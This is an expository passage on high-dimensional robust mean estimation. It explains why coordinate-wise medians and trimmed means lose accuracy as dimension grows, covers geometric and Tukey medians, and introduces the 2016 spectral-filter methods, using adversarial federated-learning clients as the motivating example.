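# Dimension dependence of coordinate-wise medians and high-dimensional robust mean estimation

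## The problem of averaging vectors when some are false

Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating an average when some of the data are false. Earlier work dealt with ordinary errors, such as a faulty instrument, a typing mistake, or a few patients from an unexpected population. Recent work usually assumes an adversary who chooses the false entries to do as much harm as possible. Statisticians have had good methods for single numbers since the 1960s, including the median. Vectors with many coordinates proved harder because the fast methods, which take the median of each coordinate separately, lose accuracy as the number of coordinates grows.

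A server receives n vectors, each a list of d numbers. An adversary chose up to a fraction ε of them freely. These vectors are corrupted and the rest are honest, but the server does not know which are which. It must apply a rule, called an aggregator, whose output is close in Euclidean distance to the average of the honest vectors.

A single false vector can move the ordinary mean anywhere. Suppose a server receives ten vectors of two coordinates, and the nine honest ones average (1, 2). An adversary who controls the tenth can move the mean to (−50, 2) by sending (−509, 2). The first coordinates then sum to 9 − 509 = −500 and the second to 18 + 2 = 20, and dividing by ten gives (−50, 2). In general, if the n − 1 honest vectors average m, sending n·t − (n − 1)·m puts the mean at any chosen t. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) uses the same attack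 to show that the mean has unbounded error even when the corrupted fraction ε is only 1/n. A server could discard a vector as long as (−509, 2), but false vectors of ordinary length that are all shifted in the same direction are much harder to detect, and most of the theory is about them.

The problem arises in federated learning, where a central server sends the current parameters of a machine-learning model to a group of clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on data that stay on its own machine and sends back an update, a vector of the changes to each parameter. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts another round. Here n is the number of clients in a round, often tens or hundreds, and d is the number of parameters, which can reach a billion. Since the server has no access to the data behind an update, a single client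 that sends a vector of its own choosing can do to the model what the tenth vector did above.

### What the adversary may see and touch

*Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Peter Huber's 1964 paper, reprinted in a later anthology as Huber (1992), proposed the older of the two standard corruption models. Each vector is drawn independently, from the honest distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution E with probability ε, so the server in effect samples from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. The adversary picks E, but it never sees the honest vectors and cannot remove any.

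Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a definition of strong contamination in which the adversary inspects all n honest vectors, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary vectors in their place. The server receives the modified set. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, explain that when the adversary can only add vectors, the missing honest samples are a random selection, whereas under strong contamination the adversary selects them after looking at their values.

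Federated learning falls between the two models. Compromised clients might wait to see what the others send, but they cannot remove an honest client's vector. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) gives "data poisoning" as the common name for an adversary who sees the sample and can only add to it. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses "strong contamination" for this same add-only adversary, but the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* and the surveys reserve that term for an adversary who can also delete from the sample.

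A guarantee against strong contamination also holds against every weaker adversary, and Kamath states the results on the fast estimators of 2016 in this form. Impossibility results are strongest when the adversary is weak, because they then apply to stronger adversaries too. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no rule can achieve an error below order ε on Gaussian data, even in Huber's model. Huber's model is also enough to cause the losses of coordinate-wise rules, since the adversary can place outliers at one far point without looking at the data.

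Whether the adversary sees the sample matters less when data are plentiful. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved that a rule that works against an adversary who cannot see the sample can be made to work against one who can, if their powers are otherwise the same, by collecting many more vectors and running the rule on a random subset. In their theorem, the number of vectors collected grows with the fourth power of the subset's size, so a rule that needs 100 vectors would require something like 100 million, before the other factors in the bound. A server with a hundred clients cannot collect that many, so it still matters there whether the adversary sees the sample.

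### Covariance, operator norm, trace, effective rank

The distance an adversary can push an average depends on how widely the honest vectors scatter, because corrupted vectors can go undetected within that scatter. A single variance describes the scatter in one dimension, but in several dimensions the scatter can differ by direction and is described by the covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the entry in row j and column k is the average product of the deviations in coordinates j and k. The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv.

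Suppose the honest vectors have two coordinates and form a cigar-shaped cloud along the rising diagonal of a scatter plot. The standard deviation is 3 along the cigar and 1 across it, so the variances are 9 and 1. The covariance matrix has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two. Its operator norm, the largest variance in any direction, is 9, and its trace, the sum of the coordinate variances, is 5 + 5 = 10. The effective rank is the trace divided by the operator norm, which is 10/9, or about 1.1. It roughly counts the directions with substantial variance, and this cloud has one, along the cigar.

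A round, or isotropic, cloud with variance 5 in every direction also has trace 10, but its operator norm is lower, at 5, and its effective rank is 2, the full number of dimensions. A rule that looks at one coordinate at a time cannot distinguish this cloud from the cigar, because both have variance 5 in each coordinate.

The effective rank can be much smaller than d. With 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the effective rank is 1,000. If one direction has variance 100 and the other 999 share the remaining 900, the trace is still 1,000 but the effective rank is 10.

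### Bias and sampling error

Even with no adversary, the average of n honest vectors differs from the mean μ of their distribution, and this distance is the sampling error. Each coordinate of the average has that coordinate's variance divided by n, and summing over coordinates gives an expected squared distance of trace(Σ)/n. In the isotropic case with variance 1, the sampling error is therefore about √(d/n), and Kamath notes that no estimator can improve on that order. Sampling error is separate from bias, which is the distance between the aggregator's output and the average of the honest vectors.

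Papers differ in which distance they bound. Work in statistics mostly bounds the distance from the output to μ, which combines sampling error with the error caused by contamination. Kamath splits the usual bounds into the ordinary sampling term and a "cost of contamination". In federated learning, the clients' data often differ so much that they share no common distribution, and the average of the honest vectors is then a more natural target than μ. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measures a third distance, from the estimator's output on corrupted data to its output on the clean data. The motivating case is the median of n Gaussian numbers when an adversary changes one of them. The standard guarantee, which bounds the distance to μ, allows the median to move by order 1/√n, but it moves by only about 1/n.

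Whether an attack does harm can depend on the choice of target. Suppose there are n = 100 clients and d = 10,000 coordinates, the honest vectors are isotropic with variance 1, and ten corrupted clients send vectors drawn from the honest distribution. The mean of all 100 vectors then lies about √(10,000/100) = 10 from the true mean μ, while the mean of the 90 honest vectors lies about 10.5 from it, so the attack helps slightly if the target is μ. But the two means are about 3.3 apart, so the attack causes a bias of that size if the target is the honest vectors' mean. No aggregator can reliably get below that bias, because it can't distinguish the ten corrupted vectors from the honest ones.

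Iverson and colleagues prove a general version for any estimator that is accurate to order √(d/n) on clean isotropic Gaussian data. For some true mean, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the vectors can typically shift the estimator's output by at least order ε + √(εd/n). The adversary can produce the √(εd/n) term just by replacing honest vectors with fresh honest draws. So when d is much larger than n, a large measured bias does not by itself show that the aggregator is poor. The size of the sampling error and whether the corrupted vectors pushed in a consistent direction also matter.

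### The one-dimensional facts

Everything in high dimension builds on what is possible for single numbers. Let the honest data be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let n be very large so that sampling error vanishes, and put a fraction ε of outliers far out on the right. The median is the point b with half of all the data below it. Only honest data lie there, and they make up 1 − ε of the total, so

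(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2,

where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below b. At ε = 0.1 this means Φ(b) = 0.556 and b = 0.14. At 0.2 the shift is 0.32, at 0.4 it is 0.97, and as ε approaches one half it grows without limit. For small ε one can replace Φ(b) by 1/2 + b/√(2π), which gives b ≈ √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε. It makes no difference whether the outliers sit at 10 or at 10 million. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues prove that, up to smaller terms, 1.25ε is the most an add-only adversary can shift the median, and also that no other rule has a better worst case.

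An adversary who can delete points as well as add them can shift the median about twice as far. It moves a tenth of the data from the left side to the right, so the median b solves Φ(b) − 0.1 = 1/2, which gives b ≈ 0.25 instead of 0.14.

The median has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Gupta, Hopkins and Price (2024), in *Beyond Catoni*, point out that on clean Gaussian data the mean reaches the same accuracy with about 36% fewer samples. More fundamentally, the median estimates the mean only if the honest data are roughly symmetric. If 80 of 100 honest clients send 0 and the other 20 send 1, the mean is 0.2 but the median is 0.

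The trimmed mean handles skewed data better than the median, and its guarantee does not require symmetry. It drops a fixed share of the values at each end, commonly ε, and averages the rest. On the Gaussian example with ε = 0.1, it removes all the outliers on the right, but it also removes a tenth of the data on the left, all of it uncorrupted. This shifts the estimate 0.21 to the right, which is somewhat worse than the median's error of 0.14.

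The accuracy any rule can achieve depends on what is assumed about the honest data, and the weakest assumption in common use is a bound on the variance. Gupta and colleagues give a short argument for the limit, which can be illustrated in one dimension with 100 clients and ε = 0.1. In the first case, 20 honest clients send +1 and 80 send 0, so the honest mean is 0.2. In the second, 20 send −1 and 80 send 0, so the mean is −0.2. The adversary may replace ten values, and in either case it flips the sign of ten of the twenty non-zero values. The server then receives ten values of +1, ten of −1 and eighty zeros. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, its estimate must be wrong in one of them by at least 0.2, which is half the honest data's standard deviation of 0.4.

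For general small ε, the same construction yields √(2ε) standard deviations, and Gupta and colleagues show that this is also achievable up to a factor close to 1. Halving a bias of order √ε requires cutting the number of corrupted clients to a quarter, which is a large practical difference from the Gaussian case. Without a bound on the variance, rare, enormous honest values can account for much of the mean, and an adversary who removes them makes that information unrecoverable.

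De Juan and Mazuelas collect the known limits for different kinds of honest data. Their comparison covers the rules above, as well as median-of-means and Catoni's estimator. Median-of-means splits the samples into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Catoni's estimator gives extreme values less weight without dropping them.

| Honest data in one dimension | Smallest possible bias, in order of magnitude | Rules that reach it |
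|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | median |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | trimmed mean |
| Finite variance | √ε | trimmed mean, median-of-means, Catoni's estimator |
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1 + r (r between 0 and 1) | ε^(r/(1+r)) | median-of-means, Catoni's estimator |

These limits are for unlimited data. With few samples, ordinary sampling error is larger. For finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas place the crossover near n = log(2/δ)/ε, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 37 samples, ignoring constants. Existing guarantees also cover only limited corruption, up to ε = 0.13 for the trimmed mean and 0.4 for median-of-means.

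These limits need not get much worse when the numbers become vectors. Suppose the variance is at most σ² in every direction, meaning that the operator norm of Σ is at most σ². Gupta and colleagues show that the best possible error with unlimited data is then √(2d/(d + 1)) times the one-dimensional σ√(2ε), again up to a factor close to 1 for small ε. The extra factor is 1 at d = 1 and stays below √2 for every d. However, their estimator that matches this limit examines every direction in space, not just the d coordinate axes, so it is infeasible to run when d is large.

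## Before 2016: what coordinate-wise rules lose as dimension grows

Examining only the d coordinate axes takes less computation than examining every direction. A server takes the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate separately and assembles the d results into one vector. The running time is roughly proportional to n times d, so the method is feasible even for a model with a billion parameters. The error within each coordinate obeys the one-dimensional limits, but the errors add up across coordinates, and an adversary can cause all of them at once with the same few vectors.

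### One attack on every coordinate

Let the honest vectors be Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, let n be very large, and let the adversary control a tenth of the vectors. In one dimension, outliers on the right shift the median by 0.14. To get the same shift in all d coordinates, the adversary does not have to divide its vectors among them. It sends (10, 10, …, 10) every time, and each copy is an outlier in every coordinate. The coordinate-wise median is then (0.14, 0.14, …, 0.14), and by Pythagoras's theorem its distance from the honest mean is

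√(0.14² + 0.14² + … + 0.14²) = 0.14·√d.

That bias is 1.4 standard deviations of one coordinate at d = 100, 140 at a million coordinates and about 4,400 at a billion. For small ε, it is about 1.25ε√d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) lists the method among the natural approaches that fail, because an error of ε in each coordinate becomes ε√d in the whole vector.

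The loss cannot exceed this order, because no single coordinate can move by more than order ε. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) show in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that, with sampling error included, the worst-case squared distance from the coordinate-wise median to the true mean is of order d times the larger of 1/n and ε². Collecting more vectors reduces the 1/n term but not the ε² term.

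Discarding long vectors does not stop the attack, because the adversary can replace the value 10 with any value above 0.14 and have the same effect on the median. If it sends (1, 1, …, 1), its vectors have length √d, which is about how far a typical honest vector lies from the mean, and no single entry looks unusual. This attack moves the median by 0.14√d but moves the ordinary mean of all the vectors by only 0.1√d, or 0.1 in each coordinate, so the median does worse than no defence. The median's advantage is that an adversary who can only add vectors cannot push it much further than 0.14√d, whereas it can push the ordinary mean any distance. Kamath points out that a still simpler rule, which discards the vectors far from the majority and averages the rest, also has a bias that grows with √d.

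The bias depends on the direction of the outliers relative to the axes. If the adversary sent (10, 0, …, 0), only the first coordinate of the median would shift, and the bias would be 0.14 at any d. Outliers along a diagonal would also cause a bias of only 0.14 if the server first rotated its coordinate system to align one axis with that diagonal. But the direction is unknown, and the adversary can choose among 2^d diagonals by picking a sign for each coordinate.

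Equivalently, for a fixed bias, the median tolerates less corruption as the dimension d grows. To keep the bias at 0.14, the corrupted fraction must fall from one in ten to about one in 9,000 with a million coordinates, and to about one in 280,000 with a billion. Classical robust statistics usually measured the breakdown point instead, the fraction of false data needed to make an estimator's error arbitrarily large. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions, so by that measure it loses nothing as d grows.

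### Trimmed means under bounded variance

On the same Gaussian data, the trimmed mean shifts by 0.21 in each coordinate, or 0.21√d overall. The error is larger when the server can assume only that the variance is bounded. Diakonikolas and Kane give the trimmed mean's error in any one direction as order √ε standard deviations, and taking the square root of the summed squares over d coordinates gives a bias of order √(εd).

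A simple distribution gives an error of this order. Let each coordinate of an honest vector independently be 3.33 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate then has mean 0.33 and variance 3.33² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1. A trimmed mean set for ε = 0.1 drops the highest and lowest tenths of the values in each coordinate, and the highest tenth includes every 3.33. Only zeros remain, so the output is the zero vector, which misses the honest mean by 0.33 in each coordinate and by 0.33√d in total. The adversary can cause this error by sending zeros or doing nothing.

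In one dimension a bias of this order is unavoidable, because the tenth of the values at 3.33 might all be false. In many dimensions the server can also use how the large values are spread across vectors. Each honest vector has the value 3.33 in about a tenth of its coordinates, and that tenth differs from vector to vector. If a corrupted tenth of the vectors were responsible for all the large values, each of them would have 3.33 in every coordinate and the rest would have it in none, which is easy to distinguish from the honest pattern. A coordinate-wise trimmed mean doesn't use this information. It drops different vectors in different coordinates, so nearly every honest vector loses its largest entries.

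The table gives the bias at ε = 0.1 with unlimited data, in units of one coordinate's standard deviation.

| Number of coordinates d | Typical distance of an honest vector from the mean | Median, Gaussian data | Trimmed mean, Gaussian data | Trimmed mean, rare large values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 140 | 210 | 330 |
| 1 billion | 31,600 | 4,400 | 6,700 | 10,500 |

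The bias does not grow relative to the honest vectors' scatter. For the median, it is 14% of a typical honest vector's distance from the mean in every row. But averaging many honest vectors cancels most of their scatter, while the bias remains.

### Unequal variances

If coordinate j has standard deviation σⱼ, the attack shifts its median by 0.14σⱼ. The trace of Σ is the sum of the σⱼ², so the squared shifts add up to 0.14²·trace(Σ) and the bias is 0.14·√trace(Σ). Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, prove the corresponding upper bound for Gaussian data. The squared error of the coordinate-wise median is at most a constant times ε²·trace(Σ), whichever set of perpendicular axes the server uses. Correlations between the coordinates make no difference, since they do not enter the trace.

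For a fixed operator norm, the trace is largest when every direction has the maximum variance, so the isotropic case is the worst and the loss is at most √d. Lai and colleagues also show that no rule can achieve a bias below order ε·√(operator norm) on Gaussian data. Since the trace is the effective rank times the operator norm, the coordinate-wise median is worse than the best possible rule by a factor of about the square root of the effective rank.

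With 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates and a total variance of 1,000, as before, the coordinate-wise median has a bias of 0.14 × √1,000, or about 4.4, however the variance is distributed. If the variance is spread evenly, this bias is about 32 times the order of the best possible. If one direction holds a tenth of the variance, so that the effective rank is 10, the factor is about 3. For updates to a billion parameters with an effective rank of 100, the factor would be about 10, rather than 31,600 with evenly spread variance.

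### What the median loses on skewed data

The median of skewed data also differs from the mean even when there is no adversary, and these errors add up across coordinates in the same way.

Suppose each coordinate independently follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Most values are small and a few are very large, so the median is only 0.69. The coordinate-wise median therefore misses the mean by 0.31 in every coordinate, which gives a Euclidean error of about 310 in a million dimensions and 9,700 in a billion. This error is more than twice what an adversary controlling a tenth of the vectors can cause on Gaussian data. If an adversary also gives a tenth of the vectors very low values in every coordinate, the median drops to 0.59 and the error grows to 0.41 per coordinate.

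A single variable's median and mean differ by at most one standard deviation, but they can differ by nearly that much. If 51 clients send 0 and 49 send 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.49, almost a full standard deviation away. This is why guarantees for the coordinate-wise median under bounded variance do not improve as the corrupted fraction ε shrinks. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) proves a lemma with the same bound for every ε up to one third: in d dimensions, the median is within 3σ√d of the true mean, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction. The lemma's failure probability is at most d·exp(−n/90) with n samples. For a billion coordinates, this limit is below 1 only when n exceeds about 1,900.

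A standard remedy for skew is to apply median-of-means to each coordinate, since group averages are less skewed than single values. For the exponential distribution, groups of three reduce the error from 0.31 to 0.11. But one corrupted vector can move its group's average arbitrarily far. With ε = 0.1, about 27% of groups of three contain at least one corrupted vector, and on Gaussian data the shift an adversary can cause in each coordinate doubles from 0.14 to 0.28. With groups of ten, 65% contain at least one, so the adversary controls the median completely.

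Without corruption, the coordinate-wise median of means is more accurate than the usual analysis shows. That analysis bounds the failure probability of each coordinate separately and adds up the d probabilities (a union bound), which gives an error of order √(trace(Σ)·log(d/δ)/n) for a failure probability δ. Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, proved that the error is of order √(trace(Σ)·log(1/δ)/n), so the d inside the logarithm is an artefact of the usual proof. They bound the sum of the squared errors directly. Among a billion coordinates a few will be badly off, but they contribute little to the sum, so the proof doesn't need to guarantee every coordinate.

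The spurious term was only a logarithm under a square root, and at d = 1 billion and δ = 0.05 it inflated the bound by a factor of about 2.8. The remaining bound is √(trace(Σ)/n), the sampling error of the ordinary mean, times a factor that depends only on δ. It also covers skewed data, because the median of the group averages is within one standard deviation of their mean, and that standard deviation shrinks as the groups grow. The √d loss under attack is therefore not a general defect of working coordinate by coordinate. Random errors in separate coordinates add up to no more than the order of the mean's own sampling error, whereas the adversary's shifts persist at any sample size. Lee and Valiant's result does not extend to a fixed corrupted fraction, because their rule uses only 3·log(1/δ) groups. At δ = 0.05 there are nine groups, so corrupting one vector in each of five groups could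 move the output anywhere.

### The geometric median

Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median does not depend on the choice of axes. It is the point with the smallest sum of Euclidean distances to all the vectors. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, and in higher dimensions convex optimization finds it quickly. Rotating the data rotates the geometric median in the same way, so the diagonal has no special role.

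At the geometric median, the arrows of length 1 pointing towards each vector sum to zero. Each arrow has the same length however far away its vector is, so a distant outlier placed by an adversary has no more influence than a near one.

Lai and colleagues place all the outliers at a single point far along the first axis. Their honest vectors are Gaussian with variance 1 in every other direction and, to keep the algebra short, variance zero along the first axis. Consider a candidate point at distance t along that axis. The arrows to the corrupted vectors all point straight outwards, so together they contribute ε. An honest vector lies about √d off to the side and only t back along the axis. Its arrow therefore points almost entirely sideways, and the sideways parts of the honest arrows cancel on average. Only a share t/√(t² + d) of each one points back towards the honest mean. The arrows balance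 when

(1 − ε)·t/√(t² + d) = ε, which gives t = ε√d/√(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.11√d, or about 1.1, 110 and 3,500 for the three dimensions in the table. The geometric median is slightly better than the coordinate-wise median's worst case, but its error also grows as √d. Again, the outliers do not have to be extreme, since any point on the axis beyond t has the same effect, including one at distance √d, where the uncorrupted vectors lie. Lai and colleagues prove the bound assuming access to the entire distribution, so more data would not help. Diakonikolas and colleagues restate it for isotropic Gaussian data and finite samples.

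The geometric median avoids most of the error that skewness causes. *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions* (2025) shows that if each coordinate depends on only a fixed number of neighbouring ones, the geometric median differs from the mean by at most order 1/d in any coordinate. The total distance is then at most order 1/√d, whereas the coordinate-wise median's grows as √d. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (Minsker and Strawn, 2023) bounds the gap independently of d for further classes of distributions. The gap is small because, in high dimensions, vectors with many nearly independent coordinates all lie at about the same distance from their mean. The geometric median is the point from which the differences to the data, each scaled to length 1, sum to zero. Near the mean, this scaling divides all the differences by nearly the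 same number, so the geometric median is close to the mean.

This protection disappears if the coordinates move together. Suppose all 100 clients are honest, and 80 send the zero vector while 20 send (1, 1, …, 1). The geometric median is the zero vector and the mean is 0.2 in every coordinate, so the two are 0.2√d apart. Something like this could happen when a minority of honest clients have data that differ from everyone else's.

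### The Tukey median

An estimator that limits the error in every direction at once avoids the √d loss. John Tukey proposed one in 1975, based on a point's depth, which measures how central the point is. Any flat boundary through the point divides space into two halves, and each half, including the boundary, contains some share of the vectors. The depth is the smallest such share over all boundaries through the point. A point at the edge of the data has a depth near zero, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth.

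A short argument shows why the Tukey median's bias does not grow with d. Suppose the data are unlimited, the honest points are isotropic Gaussian, and a fraction ε = 0.1 of all points is corrupted. Any hyperplane through the true mean has half of the honest points on each side, so each side holds at least 0.45 of all the points. The true mean therefore has depth at least 0.45, and so does the Tukey median, because it is the deepest point.

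Suppose the deepest point lies at distance s from the true mean, and the boundary through it is perpendicular to the line joining the two. The side away from the mean contains a fraction 1 − Φ(s) of the honest vectors and at most all of the corrupted ones, so its share is at most 0.9·(1 − Φ(s)) + 0.1. This must be at least 0.45, so Φ(s) ≤ 0.61 and s ≤ 0.28. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, so at a billion coordinates the bias is still at most 0.28, compared with 4,400 for the coordinate-wise median under attack. For general ε the condition is Φ(s) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε). The right-hand side reaches 1 at ε = 1/3, which Chen and colleagues give as the highest breakdown point of Tukey's median.

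With finite data there is also sampling error. Chen and colleagues proved that the squared distance from the Tukey median to the true mean is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger, and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. By their calculation, the coordinate-wise median keeps its clean-data accuracy with up to about √n outliers, and the Tukey median with up to about √(dn). For 10,000 vectors of 100 coordinates, these limits are 100 and 1,000 outliers, ignoring constants.

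Their upper bound requires n to be larger than some multiple of d. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) recounts a 1947 theorem by Richard Rado that applies to arbitrary data. It guarantees that some point has at least n/(d + 1) of the vectors on every side. With 100 clients and a billion parameters, that means only one vector on every side.

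The larger obstacle is computation. Depth is a minimum over infinitely many directions. A flat boundary can split a finite set of vectors in only finitely many ways, but that number grows exponentially with d. According to the same 2017 survey, the best known running time for finding the deepest point in three or more dimensions is of order n^(d−1). For 1,000 vectors, that means about a million steps in three dimensions and 10²⁷ in ten. At a billion steps per second, the ten-dimensional case would take some 30 billion years.

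A much better algorithm is unlikely because computing the Tukey median is NP-hard. An algorithm with running time polynomial in n and d would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) credits the hardness result to Johnson and Preparata in 1978 and Bernholt in 2006. Even finding the depth of one given point is hard, and *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) describes that problem as NP-complete when both n and d can vary. Diakonikolas and Kane report that heuristic approximations get worse as the dimension grows.

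Diakonikolas and Kane describe an algorithm that controls every direction without using depth. It chooses a finite set of directions dense enough to approximate all of them, takes the one-dimensional median along each, and uses a linear program to find a point consistent with all the results. Its bias on Gaussian data is of order ε. With the trimmed mean in place of the median, the same method handles bounded variance with a bias of order √ε standard deviations, so the factor √d disappears there too. But the number of directions is exponential in d. If it were exactly 2^d, thirty coordinates would need about a billion directions and a hundred coordinates about 10³⁰. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) noted that the most accurate existing estimators for Gaussian data, those with error proportional to ε, all still took exponential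 time.

According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either took time exponential in d or had a bias that grew as a power of d. Statisticians had known about the computational problem for decades. Kamath quotes a 1997 retrospective in which Huber asked for robust methods that could handle a regression problem with 2,000 rows and 50 columns, and observed that this requirement seemed to rule out all the recent proposals.

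## 2016: the first fast estimators whose error does not grow with dimension

In 2016 two groups independently found fast methods that avoid most or all of this loss. Fast here means that the running time is polynomial in n and d. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first such method whose error on Gaussian data depends on the corrupted fraction ε but not on the dimension d. Lai and colleagues gave one whose error grows with d only as √log d. Both methods use the covariance matrix of all the received vectors, corrupted or not, because outliers cannot move the mean far without raising the variance in that direction.

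Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of removing outliers along the direction of largest variance to an earlier algorithm for learning linear classifiers from partly corrupted data. That algorithm's error still grew with the logarithm of d.

### Outliers that move the mean raise the variance

Suppose the honest vectors are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, with d = 100 and ε = 0.1. The adversary sends the same vector every time, at distance 10 from the honest mean. A typical honest vector is also about √100 = 10 from that mean, so the server cannot identify the outliers by their distance from it. The outliers shift the mean of all the vectors by 0.1 × 10 = 1.

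The outliers do stand out along the line that joins them to the honest mean. Honest vectors have standard deviation 1 along that line, and the outliers are ten standard deviations away. Measured from the overall mean, the honest average lies 1 behind and the outliers lie 9 ahead. The honest vectors' mean squared distance from the overall mean is therefore 1 + 1² = 2 and the outliers' is 81, so the variance of all the vectors along the line is

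0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 81 = 9.9.

It would be 1 without the adversary, and it is 0.9 in every direction perpendicular to the line.

The general case follows the same steps. Suppose the corrupted vectors move the mean by a distance s in the direction of a unit vector v. The honest average then lies s behind the overall mean. For the two groups to balance, the corrupted average must lie s(1 − ε)/ε ahead of it. These two gaps alone contribute

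(1 − ε)·s² + ε·(s(1 − ε)/ε)² = (1 − ε)·s²/ε

to the variance along v. The scatter inside each group adds to this and cannot be negative, so

variance along v ≥ (1 − ε)·(honest variance along v) + (1 − ε)·s²/ε.

For small ε the last term is about s²/ε. In the example, s = 1 and the term is 9.

The server can use this inequality in reverse. Let Λ be the largest variance of the received vectors in any direction. The variance along v is at most Λ, and the honest variance is at least zero, which gives

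s ≤ √(εΛ/(1 − ε)).

Since s is the distance between the mean of all the vectors and the mean of the honest ones, this bounds the bias of the ordinary mean. If ε = 0.1 and the server measures Λ = 9, the bias is at most 1 for any d. The server does not need to know which vectors are corrupted, and if the adversary can only add vectors, the bound requires no assumptions about the honest ones. The bound is tighter if the honest variance is known to be at least 1 in every direction. A measured Λ of 1.1 then limits the bias to 0.15.

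Λ is also easy to compute. It is the maximum of vᵀΣv over unit vectors v, which equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The corresponding eigenvector is the direction of largest variance. Both can be found with standard linear algebra, without the search over directions that the Tukey median requires.

Some outliers escape this test but do little harm. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 vectors are corrupted and lie at distance 10 from the honest mean, in random directions. The server cannot tell them apart from honest vectors, but their errors mostly cancel. Their average lies only about 10/√1,000 = 0.32 from the honest mean, so they shift the overall mean by 0.03. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm only needs to catch the "consequential outliers", those that push in a common direction.

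### Stability and the certificate

An adversary under strong contamination can also delete honest vectors, which opens two further lines of attack. It can delete from one side, so that the remaining honest vectors have a different average. It can also delete honest vectors that lie far out in some direction, which lowers the variance there and makes room for outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane state a condition, stability, that limits both. They scale the data so that the honest variance is 1 in every direction and write μ for the true mean. A set S of honest vectors is (ε, δ)-stable, for some δ ≥ ε, if the following hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

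- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ lies between −δ and δ;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ lies within δ²/ε of 1.

For a Gaussian with variance 1, unlimited data and ε = 0.1, removing the lowest tenth of the points in one direction moves the average by 0.195, the most any deletion can. Removing the tenth farthest from the mean, on either side, lowers the variance the most, from 1 to 0.62. This drop of 0.38 is within the limit δ²/ε = 0.195²/0.1, so both conditions hold with δ = 0.195. For small ε, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε).

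If the honest vectors are known only to have bounded variance, δ is of order √ε. An example is the earlier distribution in which each coordinate is 3.33 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Deleting the vectors with 3.33 in the first coordinate moves that coordinate's average from 0.33 to 0. With δ this large, the second condition allows the remaining variance to be anything from about 0 to 2, so it no longer guarantees a minimum.

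Diakonikolas and Kane then prove a certificate lemma. If S is (ε, δ)-stable, the adversary replaces a fraction ε of it, and the largest eigenvalue of the received vectors' covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, then the mean of those vectors lies within order δ + √(ελ) of μ.

The proof splits the received vectors into the surviving honest ones and the corrupted ones, and writes D for the distance between the two groups' averages. Along the line joining those averages, the variance of the received vectors is at most 1 + λ and at least (1 − ε) times the survivors' variance plus ε(1 − ε)D². By the second stability condition, the survivors' variance is at least about 1 − δ²/ε, so D is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The received mean lies εD from the survivors' average, which is within δ of μ by the first condition. The received mean is therefore within δ + √(ελ) of μ, up to a constant factor.

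The first condition stops the adversary from shifting the average of the honest vectors by deleting some of them. The lower limit on the variance stops it from deleting honest vectors to reduce the variance in some direction and then hiding outliers there. The proof never uses the upper limit on the variance, but the filter needs it. Without that limit, the covariance of the honest vectors alone could have a large eigenvalue, and the algorithm would keep removing honest vectors.

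With unlimited Gaussian data, ε = 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, these steps give an error of at most about 0.42 in any dimension. The attack in the previous section gives the coordinate-wise median an error of 0.14√d, or about 4,400 when d is one billion.

### The spectral filter

If the largest eigenvalue is small, the server can output the mean. If it is large, the eigenvector points to a direction in which corrupted vectors lie unusually far out, and the server can use that direction to reduce their influence. The spectral filter repeats this until the eigenvalue is small:

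1. Discard any vector that lies far outside the range of the others, and give each remaining vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean m and the weighted covariance matrix.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue Λ and its unit eigenvector v.
4. If Λ is at or below a threshold, output m and stop.
5. Otherwise give each vector xᵢ the score τᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − m))², its squared distance from m along v.
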